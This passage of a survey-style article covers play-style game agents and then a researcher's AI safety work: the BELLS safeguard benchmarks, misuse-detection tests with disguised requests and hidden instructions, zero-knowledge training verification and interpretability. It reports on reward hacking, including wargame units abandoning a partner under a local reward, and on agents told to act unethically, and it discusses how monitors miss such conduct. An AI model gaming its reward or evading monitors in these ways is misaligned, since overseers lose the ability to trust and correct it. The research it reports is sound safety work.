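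The researchers wrote that they were "not claiming to generate human-like behaviors, but human-like play-styles," as measured by the summary data. They also warned that an agent could meet its targets in unexpected ways, especially in long games. In a strategy game, for example, it might gather the right amount of resources by a method no player would use, and so mislead the designers. They suggested adding more statistics to limit how the agent can play. Their own results already show one difference from human play, since CARMI lost about a fifth of its games while the players only won or drew theirs.

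### A harsher test of CARMI

A year later, the same team tested CARMI again as the baseline for a new agent in *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2023). They used eight training levels, one unseen level and seven statistics, which now included the hits the heroes took. CARMI won 20% of its games on the training levels and 7% on the unseen one, while the players won 89% and 91%.

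The drop from 68% to 20% on the training levels has no single established cause. The researchers used different statistics and drew each part of z independently instead of taking targets from clusters of players. Targets drawn this way can combine values that no player combines, and a policy that pursues them may have little chance of winning. CARMI's earlier results evidently depended heavily on the choice of statistics and targets.

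The new agent, AILAD, replaces the fixed distance with a learned reward. A second neural network, the discriminator, receives the statistics of a finished game and estimates whether they came from a player or from the agent. The agent's reward is higher when the discriminator classifies its games as human. In CARMI's reward, a good match on six statistics can partly make up for a bad match on the seventh. AILAD's discriminator can focus on the statistic that distinguishes the agent from players, and it can also detect unusual combinations of statistics.

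AILAD won 66% of its games on the training levels and 56% on the unseen one. The researchers also compared statistics that neither agent had trained on. On the training levels, the players kept their heroes an average of 4.7 squares apart, compared with 4.6 for AILAD and 7.9 for CARMI. But AILAD's heroes lost far more of their health than the players' did, 55% against 31%, and CARMI's lost 72%. AILAD is also harder to direct, because its z is random noise that adds variety and a designer cannot use it to choose a particular style.

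The thesis *Simulation Of Diverse Human Play-Styles In Video Games* presents three approaches for different stages of a game's production. One agent, CARI, suits the earliest stage because it needs no player data, while the other two, CARMI and AILAD, require at least a small play-test.

### Play-style agents since 2025

These game results are now history, but more recent projects use the same ideas. Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, give their agent a target as CARMI does, but train it without human data. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe a style, including the share of the score that comes from kills and the share of the map that the player visits. In each game the agent receives a random target, and its reward is

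r_t = λ × (d_(t−1) − d_t) / d_0

Here d_0 is the size of the target, because every agent starts with all its statistics at 0. The total is λ × (1 − d_T / d_0), so a perfect match earns λ whatever the target. Without the division by d_0, demanding targets would be worth more points than moderate ones, and the agent would favor learning extreme styles over average ones.

Cilan and Özgövde also trained a version of CARI in their game, a contest between two teams of two. Over 1,000 games, CARI's behaviour clustered at the edges of the space of possible styles, while UBCL's also filled the middle. This is because a designer can use a coefficient to encourage more or less of something, but not to set an amount, such as exactly 40% of the score from kills. UBCL was least accurate on the distance between teammates, which depends partly on a partner with its own target. Training UBCL took the equivalent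 of 5,500 hours of play, and to imitate a particular person, a designer must still measure that person's games first.

In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues at Sony (2026) applied CARI's approach to large commercial games. They cite the Ubisoft agents, trained in a small turn-based game, as earlier evidence that distinct play-styles can be trained through the reward. Their reward function uses the same weighted sum for style but adds a fixed reward for the main task, such as winning a fight, so that the task always counts. One agent learned 18 style components for fighting 19 kinds of enemy in *Horizon Forbidden West*. Others learned to race in *Gran Turismo 7*, with adjustable aggressiveness and tyre wear, or to walk as a simulated humanoid.

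CARI's sampling loop draws its seven style weights independently. When Capobianco and colleagues did the same with 18, the agent performed poorly because many of the styles are incompatible. So they mostly activated one style per game, at a random strength. To make up for the narrower experience, they also recalculated the reward for each recorded move as if the agent had been following four other random style settings. Style still conflicted with success. Driving gently to save tyres slows the car, and fighting a strong enemy with a weak weapon lowers the chance of winning. They therefore trained the agent across a range of weights and let the user choose the balance.

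## Work on AI safety and its links to the earlier research

Corruble's first known work on AI safety dates from 2019, when he spent three months as a visiting researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI (2019) named two topics when it welcomed him on 30 May. One was the risk of a comprehensive AI that "anticipates, satisfies, preempts all human needs and desires", and how to reduce it. The other was a simulation of how ethical values emerge in a society of learning agents.

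The simulation would have extended his multi-agent research to agents that acquire values by interacting with one another. The other topic was further from his earlier work because it concerned a hypothetical system that gives people what they want, where the danger is presumably that they stop doing things for themselves. Neither topic seems to have led to a publication.

He remains a research affiliate of the Berkeley centre. His IAPP biography says he is interested in how agents and humans can develop safe cooperation and trust over time, and in the broader question of "what do we gain and lose as individuals and as a society" when we leave more decisions, mundane or critical, to machines. This question applies even to machines that decide well, which connects it to the Berkeley topic. Corruble does not appear to have published an answer, but he has taken part in public discussion of AI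 risk. He organised the Paris AI Safety Symposium in October 2024 and spoke on "Tracking Risks in the Evolution of AI" at an IAPP conference in 2025, and the OECD lists him as a member of its Expert Group on AI Futures.

### BELLS: testing safeguards on unfamiliar failures

In 2024 Corruble co-wrote a paper on safeguards for language models with three researchers linked to the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a non-profit organisation in Paris. Researchers had built many benchmarks for the models themselves but few for safeguards, and buyers often had only the vendors' own figures. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024), in *BELLS*, proposed a collection of independent tests of three types:

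- Established failure tests compare safeguards on well-known problems, mostly with existing collections of examples.
- Emerging failure tests cover many recent kinds of failure in small numbers, to estimate how a safeguard would cope with a kind its developers did not know about.
- Next-gen architecture tests concern systems that existing safeguards were not designed for, such as agents that call a language model many times. Each test supplies a simple application, records of normal and abnormal runs, and a basic detector to show that detection is possible.

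The emphasis is on unfamiliar failures because developers discover new kinds after each release. Nobody can write a complete list in advance, and a safeguard that recognises everything on today's list may miss the next addition. Dorn and colleagues suggested keeping some tests private so that developers could not train on them. The failures in public tests gradually become familiar, so the collection needs new ones.

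They built one test, which is of the next-gen type and uses MACHIAVELLI, an existing set of 134 text adventure games. Every scene in the games is labelled for ethical violations such as lying or physical harm. They told a language-model agent either to act ethically or to do as much wrong as possible, recorded 100 runs of each kind, and deleted the instruction from the records. The detector's task was to identify which instruction the agent had received. The 200 records contain 33,600 calls to the model and 18.5 million words.

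After 80 steps of a game, the basic detector scored 0.97 on a measure that combines how many unethical runs it finds with how often its alarms are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 when half the runs are unethical, as they were here. This even split makes the task easier than real monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. With 100 runs of each kind, 90 of its 95 alarms are correct. If only 10 runs in 1,000 are bad, 9 of about 59 alarms are correct. Dorn and colleagues describe safeguarding as a search for rare anomalies, so the 0.97 is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in use. The agent had also misbehaved as much as it could throughout the game, which is easier to spot than a single lapse.

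Two difficulties in supervising agents appeared in the records. First, an agent may make a promise at step 3 and break it at step 30, so a detector that reads one step at a time will miss the breach. The set-up was partly responsible for this problem, because this agent saw only the current scene and could keep an earlier promise only by chance. Second, every available action is sometimes harmful, so a fair judgement depends on what else the agent could have done.

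Segerie, a co-author and the director of CeSIA, says in his CV that the paper appeared at a workshop of the 2024 ICML machine-learning conference. He and Dorn then worked with Hadrien Mariaccia, without Corruble, on a larger test of the established type, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025). They collected 990 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. They compared five specialised safeguards with six general language models that they simply asked whether each request was harmful.

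All six general models scored higher overall than the specialised systems. GPT-4 led with 0.93 out of 1 and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless requests, whereas the best specialised system scored 0.82 and wrongly flagged 19%. Two of the general models scored 0.83 and 0.84, too close to the best specialised system to count as better because the uncertainty ranges overlap. Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models sometimes answered requests they had themselves classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of these requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

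### Zero-knowledge verification of AI training

Corruble supervises Paul Wang, a mathematician and postdoctoral researcher at LIP6 who studies how outsiders could verify the training of the largest AI models. Some laws already depend on facts about training. The EU AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations in training for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but regulators have to rely on the developer's own report of the total. Developers are unwilling to let others inspect their data and code because both are trade secrets.

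A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In existing proofs of training, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the data and the model stay private but the training procedure is public. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a design that hides the model's architecture as well. Corruble is not an author of the paper. The protocol has three stages:

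1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash, a short code computed from the procedure, the data and the model's initial weights. Nobody can recover the data from the hash, but any later change to the data would no longer match it.
2. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. A device under the auditor's control separately hashes the traffic between the machines. Without this independent record, the developer could invent consistent results for a run that never took place.
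3. The auditor chooses a step and some random numbers within its results. The developer repeats the step from saved weights and proves that those numbers follow from the declared procedure and match the hashes.

Checking a random sample of the numbers in a result takes far less work than checking all of them, but its reliability depends on the share of numbers that are wrong. If 1% are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, that probability rises to 0.9999^4605, or about 63%.

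To enforce a limit on computation, each proof also carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t−1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

Here f(t) is the number of operations in step t, and F_max is the limit the developer declared before training. The developer cannot produce a valid proof for a step that takes the total over the limit. The auditor learns that the run stayed within the limit without seeing the data.

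So far this is a design with estimates of its overhead. Peigné and colleagues estimate that the method would add 2–10% to the computation needed to train a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, whereas an earlier estimate for zero-knowledge methods put the overhead at about 500,000 times. Most of the 2–10% comes from making the processors' calculations exactly repeatable, a part estimated from measurements with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors. The estimate excludes one common way of dividing a large model among processors, for which current repeatable methods lose 64–89% of communication speed. The design does not yet cover training by reinforcement learning, the method used for most of Corruble's own agents.

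Peigné and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible in about 36 months, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change each weight, for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has demonstrated one. They presumably mean a proof in the floating-point arithmetic that processors use, because their survey includes systems that prove backpropagation in a simplified arithmetic, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs of complete update steps. If such a proof can't be produced, they would have to redesign the protocol.

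Others working on verification are cautious about how soon zero-knowledge proofs will be ready. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes evaluating the evidence on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" for when they mature. Proofs that a model produced a given output are advancing faster. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that these proofs were for a long time many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but that researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years.

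Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supports Wang's postdoctoral position. In *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), an application on the funding platform Manifund, Wang requested about $8,000 a month for 4 to 12 months of work on the project, and reported about $60,000 from Coefficient Giving that was not for it. Manifund approved the grant. Wang thought the most likely way for the project to fail was finding only secure protocols that cost too much, or affordable ones that a dishonest developer could cheat.

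### Rewards that produce unwanted behaviour

In the Battleground experiments, one group of units trained with a local reward learned to retreat and leave its partner to fight alone. *BELLS* lists in-context reward hacking, in which a language model causes harm while pursuing a measurable goal, among the failures that safeguards should detect. It does not refer to the wargame, so the connection to those experiments is an inference.

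The 2025 follow-up found a related pattern in commercial safeguards for language models. One specialised safeguard detected about 80% of the disguised harmful requests and almost none of the plainly harmful ones. (The summary table swaps these two figures, as the results by type of harm show.) Mariaccia and colleagues call this specification gaming, satisfying the letter of an objective but not its purpose. They think the safeguard had learned to recognise what known attacks look like instead of harm itself, much as the wargame leader had learned to protect its own score instead of the army's.

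The wargame provides much better evidence about the cause. Madeira and Corruble trained the same learner with both rewards, so they could attribute the retreat to the local one. Mariaccia and colleagues tested finished products and saw only their answers. A safeguard would give the same answers without gaming any measure of success if its training data contained few plain requests, or if its developers had intended it only for disguised ones. The safeguard results make it plausible that training on a partial measure of success also causes trouble in current systems, but they do not isolate the reward as the cause.

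### Generalization beyond training

Corruble and his co-authors linked generalization to safety in *BELLS*, which states detecting unknown failures as one of its three goals. They did not relate this to CARMI, the play-style agent, which predicted some average changes on unseen game levels but did not reproduce the players' whole distribution of styles. The comparison is still useful because in both cases it is unclear how much a good average on new material proves.

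*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the latest test in the BELLS series, compared 33 safeguards from 17 developers, including general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its results suggest that whether specialised systems or general models detect better depends on the task. On plainly harmful content, the best specialised systems now matched the best general models, both detecting 93–96%, and the specialised systems typically ran about five times faster. General models had higher median detection on three of four sets of disguised requests, while two specialised detectors did best at finding instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Within a family of models, greater capability did not predict better detection.

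These results overturn part of the 2025 conclusion, that broad capability makes a good detector. The earlier finding held for five particular products but did not generalize to the field a year later.

Waibl and colleagues used a language model to write some of their test examples. A safeguard might respond to that model's style rather than the content, so they had another model paraphrase the examples. They could not rule out every overlap with training data, because about 40% of the harmful requests in their main set came from existing public collections, which developers may have used to train their safeguards. The CARMI experiment was tiny, but it separated familiar from unfamiliar material more cleanly because the researchers knew exactly which levels the agent had trained on.

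### Readable inputs and explanations of a network

CARI and CARMI are partly readable. A designer can see that CARI's reward gives 3 points for a stab, or that CARMI's target is a number of shots one standard deviation above average. These inputs show what someone asked the agent to do, but they do not explain why its network chose a particular move or guarantee that the agent will do as asked.

Suppose CARI has a large penalty for taking damage and a hero retreats behind a wall. The coefficient suggests that the hero retreated out of caution. But the network may have reacted to a nearby enemy, to the hero's low health, or to the wall itself because retreating to walls usually worked in training. To find out which, a researcher would have to examine how the network processes the situation, or change one feature at a time and see whether the decision changes.

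Three other LIP6 researchers, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), argue for such methods in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They cite safety and ethical concerns about agents trained by reinforcement learning as a reason to understand those agents. They favour direct interpretability, which extracts explanations from a network after training, over models designed to be simple enough to read. Such models are hard to scale to large networks and many agents, and often perform worse.

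Some of the methods Poupart and colleagues survey measure how much each part of the input influenced a decision. Others look for concepts in the network's internal activity and alter them to see how the behaviour changes, or trace the group of components that carries out a particular calculation. For teams of agents, they suggest using such methods to identify agents with similar roles, monitor what agents communicate, and estimate each agent's contribution to a shared result. Estimating contributions is also the credit problem behind the choice between global and local reward in Battleground, although they do not discuss that work.

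The paper is a position paper without experiments, and it describes the limits of the approach. Nobody has a correct explanation to compare the output with, some explanations have turned out to be illusions, and many are poor at predicting what a network will do next. A designer can at least test CARMI's readable target directly, by counting the shots. CARI and CARMI thus provide a way to specify and check behaviour, but they do not explain the network. Their usefulness for safety is also an inference.

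### Small game agents and large language models

One objection to all three links is that the systems differ in scale and kind. The Battleground network had about 5,200 connections, whereas Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. The game agents learned a single task from a reward with known rules. Language models first learn from vast amounts of text, and they can follow instructions, write programs and discuss their own behaviour. Researchers therefore cannot estimate a language model's failure rate from that of a wargame agent.

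Dorn and colleagues faced a similar objection when they chose text adventures to study agents. They replied that the games were meant for discovering what makes an agent's misbehaviour hard to detect, not as a realistic setting for harm. This reply is stronger for the local reward, because the conflict that made the group retreat was in the reward rather than in the small network. A more capable learner with the same reward would have the same reason to retreat, and might find it sooner. But a language model may bring other habits from its earlier training, so researchers would still have to check whether it behaves this way.

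*BELLS* gives a reason not to skip that check. GPT-4 was already accurate at moderating ordinary text, but Dorn and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this accuracy did not carry over to judging the actions of agents in the adventure games.
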